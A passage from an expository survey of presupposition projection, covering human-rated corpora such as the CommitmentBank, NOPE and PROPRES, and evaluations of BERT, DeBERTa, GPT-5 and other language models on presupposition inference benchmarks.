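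A low rating also has more than one possible cause. The reader may have understood from the context that the speaker isn't taking the presupposition for granted, which is cancellation. Or the reader may doubt the presupposition for reasons unrelated to the conversation, as with the nun and the cocktails. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a separate measure of how likely the presupposed content is, like the one Degen and Tonhauser collected.

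Certainty ratings also don't match the labels used in natural language inference. Suppose a reader is asked, "Is the speaker certain that Chet attended law school?" The reader should give a low rating if the speaker has said that Chet went straight from college to medical school, and also if the speaker has admitted to knowing nothing about Chet's education. But the right label for "Chet attended law school" is "contradiction" in the first case and "neutral" in the second.

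A high rating can mislead in a similar way, because it measures what readers think the speaker believes, not what is true. A reader may be sure that Cindy, speaking to the College Democrats, believes that Obama improved the economy, and still think she is wrong.

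## Human judgments of sentences from real texts

Some researchers take sentences from newspapers, novels and telephone calls, where the context is what the writer or speaker had already said. They have less control than if they wrote the sentences themselves, but they learn more about how presuppositions behave in ordinary English.

### The CommitmentBank

*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) collects 1,200 short passages from *Wall Street Journal* articles, British fiction and telephone conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence in which a verb that takes a clause, such as "know", "think" or "tell", appears under negation, in a question, in an if-clause or under a word such as "might". Up to two sentences or turns of conversation come before it. The passages cover 48 verbs very unevenly, and almost a third of the passages use "think".

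In one passage from the fiction, a speaker says, "What fun to hear Artemis laugh. She's such a serious child," and then adds, "I didn't know she had a sense of humor." At least eight native English speakers rated each passage. For this one, they judged how certain the speaker is that Artemis has a sense of humour. The scale ran from 3 (certain that it is true) through 0 (not certain either way) to −3 (certain that it is false).

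The first two sentences of this passage clearly support the presupposition, since Artemis has just laughed. But the last sentence would probably convey it without them, because people usually say "I didn't know" about something they have just found out. We can't tell from the passage alone how much the context contributes.

The lower half of the scale covers cases where the speaker rejects the clause. One caller, talking about pets, says, "I don't know uh that I'd trade my dog in for the world." Readers understand that this person would not trade the dog, so the speaker is committed to the opposite of the clause after "know", even though "know" is a factive verb.

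The collection isn't a random sample of English. The researchers discarded 40% to 70% of the sentences their computer search found, depending on the source, often because they couldn't turn the clause into a short, accurate question for the raters.

### How much the factive label predicts

Passages with factive verbs got higher ratings on average than the rest, but the two groups overlapped. "Know" had a lower average than "tell", "guess" and "suspect", which linguists don't usually count as factive. If the traditional division of verbs were enough to predict the ratings, passages with factive verbs would be rated close to 3 and the rest around 0.

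De Marneffe and colleagues then measured how well different facts about a passage predict its ratings. They used 982 passages, leaving out those where a word like "could" expresses something other than uncertainty, such as ability or permission. The table reports a version of the statistic R², where 0 means that a fact doesn't help predict the ratings and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly.

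| What the model knows about the passage | R² |
|---|---|
| Which verb it is | 0.228 |
| Whether the verb is factive | 0.126 |
| Whether the subject is "I" or "we", "you", or someone else | 0.124 |
| Whether the verb is under negation, in a question, and so on | 0.091 |
| Whether the main clause is about the past, present or future | 0.078 |
| Whether it comes from news, fiction or a phone call | 0.062 |

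The factive label was therefore no more useful than knowing who the subject is. A model that combined the verb with the last four facts in the table reached only 0.35.

In about two thirds of the passages, some readers gave ratings that indicate projection and others did not. In one phone call, a speaker hears that a man on steroids ballooned when he stopped working out, and answers, "I didn't know it did that." Five people gave this a 0, four gave it a positive rating and three gave it a negative one. Some of them may have rated what the speaker knew before hearing the story. No fact about the passage can predict such differences between its readers, so even a very good theory would probably fall well short of 1. It is fairer to compare the factive label with the verb itself, which predicts nearly twice as much.

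The mixture of passages also affects the result. "Know" appears in 122 of the 982 passages, and 47 of those are negated sentences from phone calls. In many of these, as in the remark about the dog, "I don't know that" means roughly "I don't think that". De Marneffe and colleagues suggest that such uses of "know" and "believe" explain the low ratings for negation in the phone calls. When they looked only at "know" with a third-person subject, the ratings for these negated sentences were higher. This conversational use of "I don't know that" may therefore partly explain why the factive label is a weak predictor of the ratings and the subject is a strong one.

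This habit doesn't explain all the variation with "know". Every reader gave "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" a 3, while "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25, though both are questions to "you" with the same verb. The first is a common way of telling someone a fact. The second asks for evidence and follows the comment "Rather a long shot wasn't it?", which already suggests doubt.

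### What the preceding sentences contribute

In the 2021 talk *Can neural networks identify speaker commitment?*, de Marneffe used two passages to show that context affects whether readers take the clause after "remember" to be true. One describes a man who now has statues everywhere and ends, "No one remembers he had a younger brother." Readers conclude that he did have a younger brother. In the other, an only child says, "I was lucky," and then, "I don't remember that I was ever lonely." Readers don't conclude that the speaker was ever lonely.

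The contrast is real, but the preceding sentences may not cause it. The first passage is about what other people remember, while in the second the speaker reports on their own memory. A speaker who took the clause for granted would be unlikely to say the second sentence, just as they would be unlikely to say "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive". The two sentences would probably differ even if each appeared alone.

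De Marneffe and colleagues did try to measure the contribution of the context. For 558 passages from the news and fiction, they showed new participants only the preceding sentences, without the one containing the verb, and asked the same question about the speaker's certainty. In the terms used for the law school examples, most of the contexts were neutral:

| Average rating from the context alone | Share of passages |
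|---|---|
| 1 or higher (the context supports the clause) | 17% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 74% |
| −1 or lower (the context counts against the clause) | 9% |

These averages predicted the ratings for the full passages poorly, with an R² of 0.036. Plausibility had a clear effect in the experiments on Mia and the cocktails, but those experimenters chose facts that made the clause much more or much less likely, and most real contexts do neither. De Marneffe and colleagues give the same explanation for the low R².

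The context-only ratings also don't capture every effect of context. As in the pencil conversation, a preceding sentence can change the question under discussion without affecting how likely the clause is.

People who read the phone calls also could not hear the speakers' intonation. Mahler, de Marneffe and Lai (2020), in *The prosody of presupposition projection in naturally-occurring utterances*, therefore collected new ratings from people who listened to the recordings. Other participants picked the word that sounded most prominent in the final sentence of each passage. The analysis covered 350 passages.

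With factive verbs, ratings were about 1.5 points lower when the most prominent word was in the clause after the verb than when it was in the main clause. With other verbs, its position made no difference. The result for factive verbs agrees with the experiments on stress, but it is based on only 12 passages with the prominent word in the main clause and 50 with it in the clause after the verb. Prominence was also less clear in real speech than in laboratory speech, and more than 70% of listeners chose the same word in only 26% of the sentences.

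### How NOPE was built

The CommitmentBank covers only verbs that take a clause, so it leaves out phrases like "stop smoking" and "finish law school". NOPE, the collection by Parrish and colleagues that includes the example about Chet, covers ten types of trigger. The researchers found 2,482 candidate passages in a large corpus of American English and kept 1,279. Each consists of a sentence with a trigger and the two sentences before it.

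Parrish and colleagues wrote a negated version of each trigger sentence by hand. "Taoism reconnects aging to the great cycles of nature" became "Taoism doesn't reconnect aging to the great cycles of nature." They also wrote out the supposed presupposition, in this case that aging was once connected to those cycles. In 102 passages the original was already negated, so they removed the negation instead. They made small changes to about one sentence in eight, such as deleting "already" where it would sound odd after "not".

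For each version, five people read the whole passage and rated how likely the written-out statement was to be true, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 100 (certain). Raters for the CommitmentBank instead judged how certain the speaker was.

The researchers then converted the ratings into the three labels used in natural language inference. They set two cut-off points for each participant, based on that person's answers to ordinary inference questions. The cut-offs averaged 93.5 and 5.4. Ratings above the upper cut-off counted as "entailment", ratings below the lower one as "contradiction", and ratings in between as "neutral". The researchers gave each item the majority label from its five participants and dropped the 5.1% of items without a majority.

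They also checked that participants weren't simply agreeing with any statement that repeated words from the passage. For 200 items they made a small change to the statement, such as turning two sides of a town into three. Participants rejected most of the altered statements.

### How often negation removes the inference

The table shows how the label changed when the final sentence of a passage was negated. "Lost" means the label was "entailment" for the plain sentence and something else for the negated one. "Gained" means the opposite. The rows don't all add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few items switched between "neutral" and "contradiction". Some examples are shortened.

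| Trigger type | Example and presupposition | Lost | Gained | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause-embedding verbs | We'll realize that's a mistake. (It is a mistake.) | 62.7% | 3.0% | 31.3% |
| Change of state | Images snapped into focus. (They weren't in focus before.) | 21.0% | 6.0% | 73.0% |
| Verbs with "re-" | Holly re-entered the room. (She had entered it before.) | 16.6% | 4.8% | 78.6% |
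| Embedded questions | Julia knows why Lisa likes the cat. (Lisa likes it.) | 12.6% | 5.3% | 82.1% |
| Aspectual verbs | I began preparing to die. (I wasn't preparing before.) | 11.5% | 13.0% | 74.8% |
| Clefts | It is the horse racing that is just for children. (Something is just for children.) | 9.7% | 1.9% | 88.3% |
| Implicatives | The survivors managed to scramble out. (They tried.) | 7.1% | 21.4% | 70.0% |
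| Comparatives | That is a bigger problem than the claim. (The claim is a problem.) | 5.4% | 17.4% | 76.1% |
| Numeric determiners | Both protagonists defy a political force. (There are two protagonists.) | 2.5% | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| Temporal adverbs | Lisa petted the cat after she washed her hands. (She washed them.) | 2.4% | 1.6% | 96.0% |

Outside the first row, negation usually did not change the label, and most labels were "entailment". The standard view that presuppositions survive negation is therefore reasonably accurate for real sentences.

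The 62.7% for clause-embedding verbs doesn't measure how often verbs like "know" or "realize" lose their presuppositions, because the group also includes "think" and "say", which presuppose nothing about the clause after them. Participants often accepted that a man's case was hardly unique when airline officials said so, presumably because they trusted the officials. When the officials "don't say" it, participants no longer have that reason to accept it. Parrish and colleagues included such verbs on purpose, because experiments have found no sharp line between factive verbs and the rest.

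#### Are clefts an exception?

Parrish and colleagues chose clefts and numeric determiners such as "both" as examples of hard triggers, and describe cancellation as extremely uncommon with them. This is true of numeric determiners, but with clefts the inference disappeared in 9.7% of items. That is more often than with implicatives, comparatives or temporal adverbs, and nearly as often as with aspectual verbs such as "stop".

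These percentages are based on few items. The 9.7% corresponds to about ten clefts out of 103, and the 7.1% to about ten implicatives out of 140, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between clefts and temporal adverbs is less likely to be due to chance, since only about three temporal adverb items lost the inference.

Another problem with the comparison is that it counts implicative items that had no inference to lose. About 30 of the 140 were labeled "entailment" only under negation. Without these and the two that changed in some other way, the rate for implicatives is at least 9.3%. The true rate is higher if any of the remaining items were "neutral" both times, which is likely because implicatives had an unusually large share of "neutral" labels. On this calculation, clefts may not have lost the inference more often than implicatives.

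Noise may also explain some of the ten clefts. Parrish and colleagues suspect that noise in the human labels is one reason language models did slightly worse on NOPE's clefts than on artificial ones. The figure is therefore weak evidence that clefts are soft triggers, but it does count against assuming that every reader will draw the inference from a "hard" trigger.

#### Weak inferences and cancelled ones

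A label can change even if readers' opinions barely do. With the average cut-off points, five ratings of 95 produce "entailment" and five ratings of 92 produce "neutral". Someone who gives a 92 still thinks the presupposition is very probably true, so a "neutral" label here doesn't mean that the presupposition was cancelled.

The wording of the trigger sentence can also weaken an inference. Participants accepted that Brother S wasn't crying beforehand when they read that he "burst into tears", but were mostly neutral when they read that he "didn't burst into tears". Parrish and colleagues' suggested explanation depends on the verb "burst", not on the preceding sentences: someone can cry softly before bursting into tears.

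In other cases, the problem may be how the researchers stated the presupposition. For change-of-state verbs and implicatives, they couldn't simply copy words from the trigger sentence, and they acknowledge that some "neutral" labels may reflect their phrasing. An example from another group is odd for a different reason. They list "You can rationalize rewarding illegality" as the presupposition of "I fail to see how you can rationalize rewarding illegality", although the natural reading is that the speaker thinks nobody can.

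The "gained" column shows that the plain sentence doesn't always convey what linguists expect. One article reports that ecosystem type is a stronger predictor than sequence quality. Participants did not conclude that sequence quality is a predictor, perhaps because the sentence could be true even if sequence quality predicts nothing.

#### Contexts written for a different sentence

All but 102 of NOPE's contexts originally preceded a sentence without negation. A plain statement normally entails what it presupposes, so writers are unlikely to put one after a context that rules the presupposition out. Cancelling contexts should therefore be rare in NOPE because of how the researchers collected it. When people negate a sentence themselves, they may well be correcting somebody, and the context may cancel the presupposition more often.

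The added negation can also have the opposite effect and lower ratings, because a sentence that fits its context badly may confuse readers. Parrish and colleagues excluded the clearest failures, such as a sentence in which a dog "didn't start digging and uncovered the bone", but milder ones may remain. In the CommitmentBank, by contrast, the negation or question was already in the original text.

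### Rating the same sentence with and without its context

Parrish and colleagues treat the share of lost inferences as a sign of how sensitive each trigger is to context. But the plain and negated versions of an item have the same context, so comparing them shows the effect of negation, not context. Comparing different items doesn't isolate the effect of context either, because the verb, content and wording also change.

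| What participants read | CommitmentBank | NOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Context and trigger sentence | All passages | All passages |
| Context alone | 558 passages | None |
| Trigger sentence alone | None | None |

The last row is needed to measure the effect of context. Suppose a new group of people rated NOPE's negated sentences without the two sentences before them. About one in five of the change-of-state items lost the inference under negation when readers had the context. If these items got the same low ratings without it, the sentence or its content would be responsible. If the ratings went up, the context would have been cancelling the presupposition. The comparison might also reveal items in which the inference depends on a supporting context, which can't be identified from the full passages alone.

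Such a study would also provide human ratings of isolated sentences, which would help in judging language models. Researchers have run models on both corpora with and without the preceding text, but they compare the results with ratings from people who read the context. For the CommitmentBank, de Marneffe and colleagues have already released the context-only averages for individual passages, so a researcher would mainly need to add ratings of the last sentence alone.

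The versions with and without context should go to different participants, since people can't forget a context they have just read. The researcher would also have to replace pronouns such as "she" with names, or readers wouldn't know whom the sentence is about. Even then, Simons and colleagues argue, people who see a single sentence tend to imagine a context for it. The study would therefore compare judgments made in the real context with judgments made in contexts that readers imagine.

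Collections of isolated sentences can't show the effect of context by themselves. For *PROPRES* (2023), Asami and Sugawara collected human judgments without any context, which they name as a limitation. Comparing their results with NOPE's would not measure this effect either, because the sentences are different.

Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, come closer to the design described here. They divided 120 people into two groups, who rated the same 90 sentences. For "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", participants judged from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Jack has a wetsuit. One group saw only the sentence, and the other also read a brief background remark, for example that the person is from Toronto.

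When the item was common and the if-clause was clearly relevant to owning it, as with a college student and a smartphone, the remark barely changed the average rating, which was about 5.34 without it and 5.38 with it. But people without the remark rated if-clauses that were only somewhat relevant, such as liking swimming in the case of the wetsuit, about as highly as the clearly relevant ones, while people with the remark rated them lower. The researchers conclude that even a minimal context makes readers weigh the evidence more finely.

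That conclusion is plausible but not secure. They analysed the groups separately, and a statistically significant pattern in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the remark made the difference. The study also can't show how often context cancels a presupposition. Being from Toronto has little to do with owning a wetsuit, so the remark is neutral context. The researchers wrote all the sentences themselves, used only possessives such as "his wetsuit" as triggers, and included no negation.

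*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports about 50 ratings for each of nearly 500 sentence pairs, which were not specifically about presupposition. For some pairs, the ratings formed separate clusters rather than scattering around one answer, and disagreement persisted when raters saw different amounts of context. If presuppositions behave similarly, a study of NOPE's sentences would need more than five ratings for each version to tell whether a cancelling remark changes some readers' minds completely or everyone's slightly.

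## Tests of language models on isolated sentences

Isolated-sentence tests of presupposition often use constructed sentences. A program can generate thousands of these from a few templates, and the researchers control which trigger appears and what it is embedded under. A model's score measures how often the model agrees with linguistic theory if the gold labels come from theory, or with readers if the labels come from human ratings, as in NOPE and the CommitmentBank.

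### Sentences with almost no content

The linguists Aaron White and Kyle Rawlins began the MegaVeridicality collection to find out how much a verb conveys by itself. A typical sentence is "Someone didn't think that a particular thing happened". Readers have no opinions about "a particular thing", as they would about whether a nun drinks cocktails, so their answers should depend only on the verb and the grammar around it.

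White, Rudinger and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models*, extended the collection to 3,938 sentences, covering 1,969 combinations of a verb and a sentence pattern, each with and without "not". Ten people labeled each sentence by answering a question such as "Did that thing happen?" with "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no".

Comparing a sentence with its negation helps to separate presuppositions from entailments. Both "Someone forgot that a particular thing happened" and its negation suggest that the thing happened. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) points out that "forget to" works differently, since someone who forgot to do a thing didn't do it, but someone who didn't forget to do it did.

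The neural networks that White and colleagues tested often seemed to predict whether an event happened only from whether the sentence contained "not". On a scale where high numbers mean that the event happened, people's answers put "Someone faked that something happened" at −3.15, but the networks' combined prediction was 0.86. For "Someone didn't hesitate to do something", people's answers gave 1.86 and the networks' combined prediction was −0.92. A combination of several networks that weren't given the main verb did as well as a combination of networks that were. The worst errors concern entailments rather than presuppositions, but a network that makes so little use of the verb will also have trouble distinguishing "know" from "think".

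Results from sentences in which the clause after the verb has little content may not carry over to ordinary sentences. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) reports that people's answers tended to match the expected labels less often when that clause had natural content. People often accepted the clause as true even when somebody had only claimed or heard it.

### IMPPRES

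Jeretič and colleagues built IMPPRES, a benchmark of more than 25,000 sentence pairs, to find out whether models trained on ordinary natural language inference data recognize presuppositions and implicatures. Their program fills templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The resulting sentences are grammatical but sometimes bizarre, as in "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

The presupposition part covers possessives such as "Jo's cat", clefts, "only", "both", phrases like "all six roses", verbs of change, and embedded questions such as "why Candice testified". Each trigger appears in a plain statement, under negation, in a question, in an if-clause and in a statement about what might be so. A negated item looks like this:

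> Premise: Jo's cat didn't yawn.
> Hypothesis: Jo has a cat.
> Label: entailment

The same premise also appears with "Jo doesn't have a cat", labeled "contradiction", and with "Amy has a cat", labeled "neutral". Jeretič and colleagues based the labels on theory. They assume that every presupposition projects from every embedding, so "Jo has a cat" gets the same label for all five premises. They collected no human ratings to check this.

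The study also included control items, because a model that processes a sentence as if "not" were absent will get projection right by accident. "Jo's cat didn't yawn" contradicts "Jo's cat yawned", and a model that fails to identify the contradiction isn't processing the negation correctly.

The researchers tested three models, all trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by people. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, turns each word into a list of numbers and adds up the lists for each sentence, so word order has no effect. InferSent reads the words in sequence. BERT, the strongest of the three, had already learned from a large amount of text by predicting missing words.

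Models can learn little about presupposition from MultiNLI itself. When three experts examined 200 of its sentence pairs, at least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only eight.

| | Bag of words | InferSent | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MultiNLI | 49.6% | 67.6% | 86.6% |
| IMPPRES controls | At or below chance | At or below chance | Well above chance |
| Labels the presupposition "entailment" when the trigger is embedded | At least 90% | Rarely | At least 80% |

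The last row counts only cases where the model got the matching control right and recognized the presupposition in the plain statement. BERT always recognized it with "only", with possessives, and with clefts when the hypothesis was that somebody did what the cleft described. It almost never recognized it when the hypothesis involved a number, as when "Both flowers that bloomed died" was paired with "Exactly two flowers bloomed". The word "exactly" may partly explain this, since Jeretič and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI's writers used it mostly in neutral hypotheses.

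#### How a model can ignore word order and still score well

A reader can usually conclude that Jo has a cat from seeing "Jo's cat" anywhere in a sentence. This holds even if the sentence also contains "not", "if" or "might", wherever they appear, because the presupposition projects from all of them. A model that merely associates "Jo's" and "cat" in the premise with "Jo has a cat" will therefore give the right answer in every embedding.

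A model that ignores word order would fail on a pair like "Jo's cat didn't chase Amy" and "Amy's cat didn't chase Jo". These contain the same words, but only the first suggests that Jo has a cat. Jeretič and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design IMPPRES to test such cases.

The bag-of-words model's score of 90% also excludes most of the model's answers about projection, because the model did no better than chance on the controls.

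None of the three models did reliably better than chance on the neutral items, where the premise is about Jo's cat and the hypothesis is about someone else's cat. A model can therefore score well on projection without tracking who owns the cat.

### Changing the items to expose surface cues

In *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, Kabbara and Cheung (2022) altered the IMPPRES items to see whether BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, would change their answers accordingly. In one test they replaced the names in the premises. A premise that is now about Mary's handyman doesn't establish whether Bill has one, so the label becomes "neutral". In other tests they kept the labels but cut off the second half of the premise or shuffled the words of both sentences.

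The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 33. The original scores are lower than the projection results above because they include all the neutral items and controls.

| Example and presupposition | Original | New names | Half the premise | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's handyman won. (Bill has a handyman.) | 70.6 | 26.3 | 67.6 | 52.2 |
| Sue learned why Candice testified. (Candice testified.) | 66.4 | 28.6 | 50.2 | 52.3 |
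| It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. (Someone disliked Veronica.) | 63.0 | 15.8 | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| Only Lucille went to Spain. (Lucille went to Spain.) | 62.3 | 39.4 | 32.9 | 52.7 |
| All six roses that bloomed died. (Exactly six roses bloomed.) | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.7 | 40.7 |
| Both flowers that bloomed died. (Exactly two flowers bloomed.) | 32.6 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 34.0 |
| The cat escaped. (The cat used to be captive.) | 30.4 | 36.8 | 37.3 | 27.8 |
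| Tom's car that broke bored this committee. (Tom has exactly one car that broke.) | 23.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 | 36.4 |
| It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. (Exactly one person disliked Veronica.) | 11.1 | 20.3 | 36.0 | 21.8 |

With the new names, BERT's accuracy fell most in the four sets where it had done well. In the cleft set with "someone", it fell from 63.0% to 15.8%, so BERT usually drew a conclusion about one person from a sentence about another.

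BERT did slightly better on clefts cut in half than on the full sentences, even though half of "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica" may be just "It is Sandra", which gives no reason to think that anyone disliked Veronica. BERT seems to have got some answers from the hypothesis alone. In a sample of 100 clefts, it was right every time the hypothesis contained "no one", where the correct label was "contradiction", but only 53% of the time otherwise.

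The other shortened and shuffled items are weaker evidence. In the possessive set, the trigger is always in the first half of the premise, so cutting the rest removes nothing important. If many presuppositions depend little on word order, shuffling the words should only moderately reduce performance, even for a model that has learned the right rule.

Kabbara and Cheung also removed the possessed noun, so that "Alice's painting is amazing" became "Alice is amazing". The new sentence neither implies nor rules out that Alice has a painting, so the correct label becomes "neutral". BERT's accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 62.4% and RoBERTa's from 64.8% to 35.2%. Kabbara and Cheung conclude that the models failed to detect the change.

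That underrates BERT. Of the 707 pairs it had labelled "entailment", it kept that label for only four after the change and switched 555 to "neutral". Its main error was labelling more than a third of the altered pairs "contradiction". Many of the hypotheses in those pairs presumably contained "not", as in "Alice doesn't have a painting", and models trained on MultiNLI tend to treat "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction.

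### Does training on discourse help?

Presuppositions help connect a sentence with what came before, so a model that has learned how sentences fit together might recognize presuppositions better. In *Investigating the Effect of Pre-finetuning BERT Models on NLI Involving Presuppositions*, Kabbara and Cheung (2023) trained BERT on an extra task before training it on MultiNLI. The extra task was to classify the relation between neighbouring pieces of text, to tell a coherent passage from a shuffled one, or to detect sarcasm, with two datasets for each task.

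BERT's average accuracy on the presupposition part of IMPPRES rose from 44.8% to between 45.7% and 47.4%. To check that the extra data alone wasn't responsible, Kabbara and Cheung repeated the training with random labels, and the average fell to between 41.8% and 44.0%. Training on grammatical categories or on names of people and places also lowered the average. Training BERT only to predict missing words in the same texts raised the average for two of the six datasets and lowered it for the rest.

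These comparisons suggest that the choice of task matters, but the gains are small and uneven. In the best run, most of the improvement came from two of the nine sets, with hypotheses like "Exactly one person disliked Veronica" and "Tom has exactly one car that broke". Scores on the second set also varied widely in the runs where BERT was trained only to predict missing words, from 11% to 39% depending on the dataset.

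The corrected answers also show little about projection. Kabbara and Cheung looked at possessive items that BERT got right only after extra training on one of three datasets. Over 95% of them were neutral, such as "That actor's politics didn't upset Nancy" paired with "Kenneth has politics". BERT had become better at detecting that Kenneth was irrelevant, which is useful but has little to do with negation.

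### PROPRES and human disagreement

Asami and Sugawara, who made *PROPRES*, first checked how well people agree with the labels in IMPPRES. They collected an average of 9.4 answers for each of 900 pairs. In plain statements, where the presupposition is also an entailment, people agreed with the label more than 87% of the time for most triggers, but only 66% of the time for verbs of change. One item is labelled as if "Omar is hiding Ben" implies that Ben was out in the open before, which is far from certain.

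Agreement was also only 74% for "exactly one person" with clefts and 72% for "exactly one" with possessives. Extra training had raised BERT's scores most on these two kinds of item, so its answers there more often matched labels that many readers reject.

PROPRES itself has 12,000 pairs, half of them controls. It crosses six kinds of trigger with five environments:

- The triggers are "again", verbs like "stop", factive verbs, manner adverbs such as "slowly", comparatives, and words like "before" and "after".
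- The environments are the plain statement, negation, a question, an if-clause and "might".

Asami and Sugawara derived provisional labels from theory, but argue that a benchmark shouldn't fix gold labels for projection when people's judgments vary. They collected an average of more than 50 human labels per pair for 600 of the 6,000 presupposition pairs, and evaluated the models against these.

People's answers varied widely even though none of the sentences had any context. The presupposition projected in about 55% to almost 100% of answers, depending on the trigger and the environment. The table shows some of the lower figures, along with cases where people largely agreed but DeBERTa, the best model in the study, differed from them. A dash means DeBERTa failed too many controls for its answers to be informative.

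| Sentence | Presupposition | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man did not hurt others seriously. | He hurt others. | 58% | 9% |
| If the man had hurt others seriously, ... | He hurt others. | 62% | 14% |
| The man might hurt others seriously. | He hurt others. | 55% | – |
| The man did not shed tears again. | He had shed tears before. | 76% | 95% |
| Tom might sing after reading. | Tom read. | 55% | – |
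| The lady might sing better than Tom. | Tom sang. | 57% | – |
| It isn't that guest who complained. (IMPPRES) | Someone complained. | 90% | 65% |
| If all nine actors that left slept, ... (IMPPRES) | Exactly nine actors left. | 92% | 45% |

The percentages are averages over several sentences of the same kind. Results also varied by adverb. Under negation, the presupposition projected in 43% of answers with "angrily" and 67% with "easily".

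Asami and Sugawara suggest that readers were unsure about manner adverbs because writing doesn't show stress, and that this affected the ratings of "Amanda didn't clap loudly". "The man did not shed tears again" is ambiguous in another way, since it can either deny that he cried a second time or mean that he once again didn't cry. The second reading presupposes an earlier occasion when he didn't cry, so a reader who rejects the expected presupposition, that he had cried before, may have drawn a different one.

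For "The man did not hurt others seriously", DeBERTa almost always gave the answer that a minority of readers chose. A benchmark that used the majority answer as its gold label would mark DeBERTa wrong on nearly all such items, but it would also mark about four in ten human answers wrong. A more accurate criticism is that DeBERTa's answers were nearly uniform even though people disagreed.

The human data have problems too. In the main experiment, Asami and Sugawara excluded 352 of 635 participants for making too many errors on the controls. The remaining participants still took "Did the boy cut the tree again?" to imply that he did cut it again in 47% of their answers. This readiness to accept what a question only asks about may inflate the measured rate at which presuppositions project from questions. The figures for negation are more trustworthy because the remaining participants did well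 on the negation controls.

### Tests of newer models

BERT and its relatives need training on labelled sentence pairs before they can do NLI. Newer models can attempt the task from instructions alone, but researchers have continued to test them on similar sentences. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) describes a test of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in which the labels come from theory. Putting a premise under a presupposition trigger, such as a factive verb, leaves the label unchanged, while putting it under a non-factive verb changes the label to "neutral". *PUB* (2024), a broader benchmark, takes 1,800 items from IMPPRES and NOPE for its presupposition task, so a model's score combines agreement with theory (IMPPRES) and agreement with readers (NOPE).

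The wording of the instructions also varies. *Let's CONFER* (2025), a study of presuppositions in conditionals, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models by asking whether the hypothesis necessarily follows from the premise. The label "entailment" for the law school sentence depends on a looser standard, "most likely true". According to Azin and colleagues, the study found that models' handling of presuppositions fails to generalize to complex conditionals. They say a follow-up, *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), found that models broadly agree with people, but through shallow pattern matching.

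#### When theory and readers disagree

Azin and colleagues also gave their own 90 conditionals to four models, including GPT-5, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings instead of a fixed label. Both the models and the participants rated on a scale from 0 to 7. The table shows the models' average ratings for conditionals without a background remark.

| Model | Relevant if-clause ("If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit") | Somewhat relevant ("likes swimming") | Irrelevant ("likes coffee") |
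|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |

People gave clearly lower ratings when the if-clause was irrelevant. GPT-5 and Gemini gave higher ratings in that case, and their ratings of individual sentences did not correlate significantly with people's. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did better, but their correlations were still weak (0.21 and 0.25).

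GPT-5 and Gemini, however, shifted in the direction predicted by the theory that motivated the experiment. "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" suggests outright that John has a sister, because flying to London has nothing to do with having one. When the if-clause is relevant, as when it says that Jack is a diver, the hearer may conclude only that Jack has a wetsuit if he is a diver. An irrelevant if-clause should therefore make the presupposition stronger. People may have rated the coffee drinker as less likely to have a wetsuit because few coffee drinkers own one, regardless of what the sentence presupposes.

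Azin and colleagues criticize GPT-5 for rating both the diver's wetsuit and the coffee drinker's 6, and for relying on the possessive in its explanation. Relying on the possessive is reasonable if the speaker is honest and well informed, and the instructions told everyone to assume this.

The researchers also had another model, Claude Haiku 4, grade the explanations against a checklist drawn from theory. Without the background remark, GPT-5 and Gemini met over 70% of the criteria, and the smaller models met about half. The models whose ratings were least like people's gave the explanations that best fitted the theory. This may be partly because larger models are better at writing explanations.

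#### GPT-5.2 on Japanese focus particles

The most recent results are from *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026), which tests seven models on Japanese particles such as *mo* ("also") and *shika* ("only"). "Taro-*mo* might have come" presupposes that somebody other than Taro came, as "Taro might have come too" does in English.

Mikami and Yanaka started from an existing collection by specialists in formal semantics, added their own items, and used GPT-5.1 to produce versions with different content words. Three native speakers without training in linguistics then labelled a sample of these to check the experts' labels. The researchers generally kept an item and its variants only if the majority agreed with the expert label, which left 5,737 items.

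GPT-5.2 had the highest overall accuracy, 85.1%, but it scored only 41.5% on the 1,057 items that depend on a presupposition. This implies an accuracy of about 95% on the other items. The table shows its accuracy on presupposition items for the more common particles.

| Particle | Rough meaning | Presupposition items | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dake* | only | 47 | 83% |
| *shika* | only (with a negated verb) | 83 | 54% |
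| *mo* | also | 168 | 47% |
| *made* | even | 148 | 45% |
| *sura* | even | 160 | 40% |
| *nado* | such as | 116 | 38% |
| *toka* | such as | 119 | 34% |
| *sae* | even | 168 | 28% |

The lowest score, for *sae*, is not the most serious one, because linguists disagree about whether *sae* presupposes that somebody else did the same thing. The result for *mo* is more serious because its presupposition is well established. The experts' labels are also unlikely to be the problem, since readers agreed with them even though the instructions said to choose "entailment" only if the hypothesis was necessarily true. However, the researchers dropped items on which readers disagreed with the experts, so a model could get no credit for agreeing with the readers on those items.

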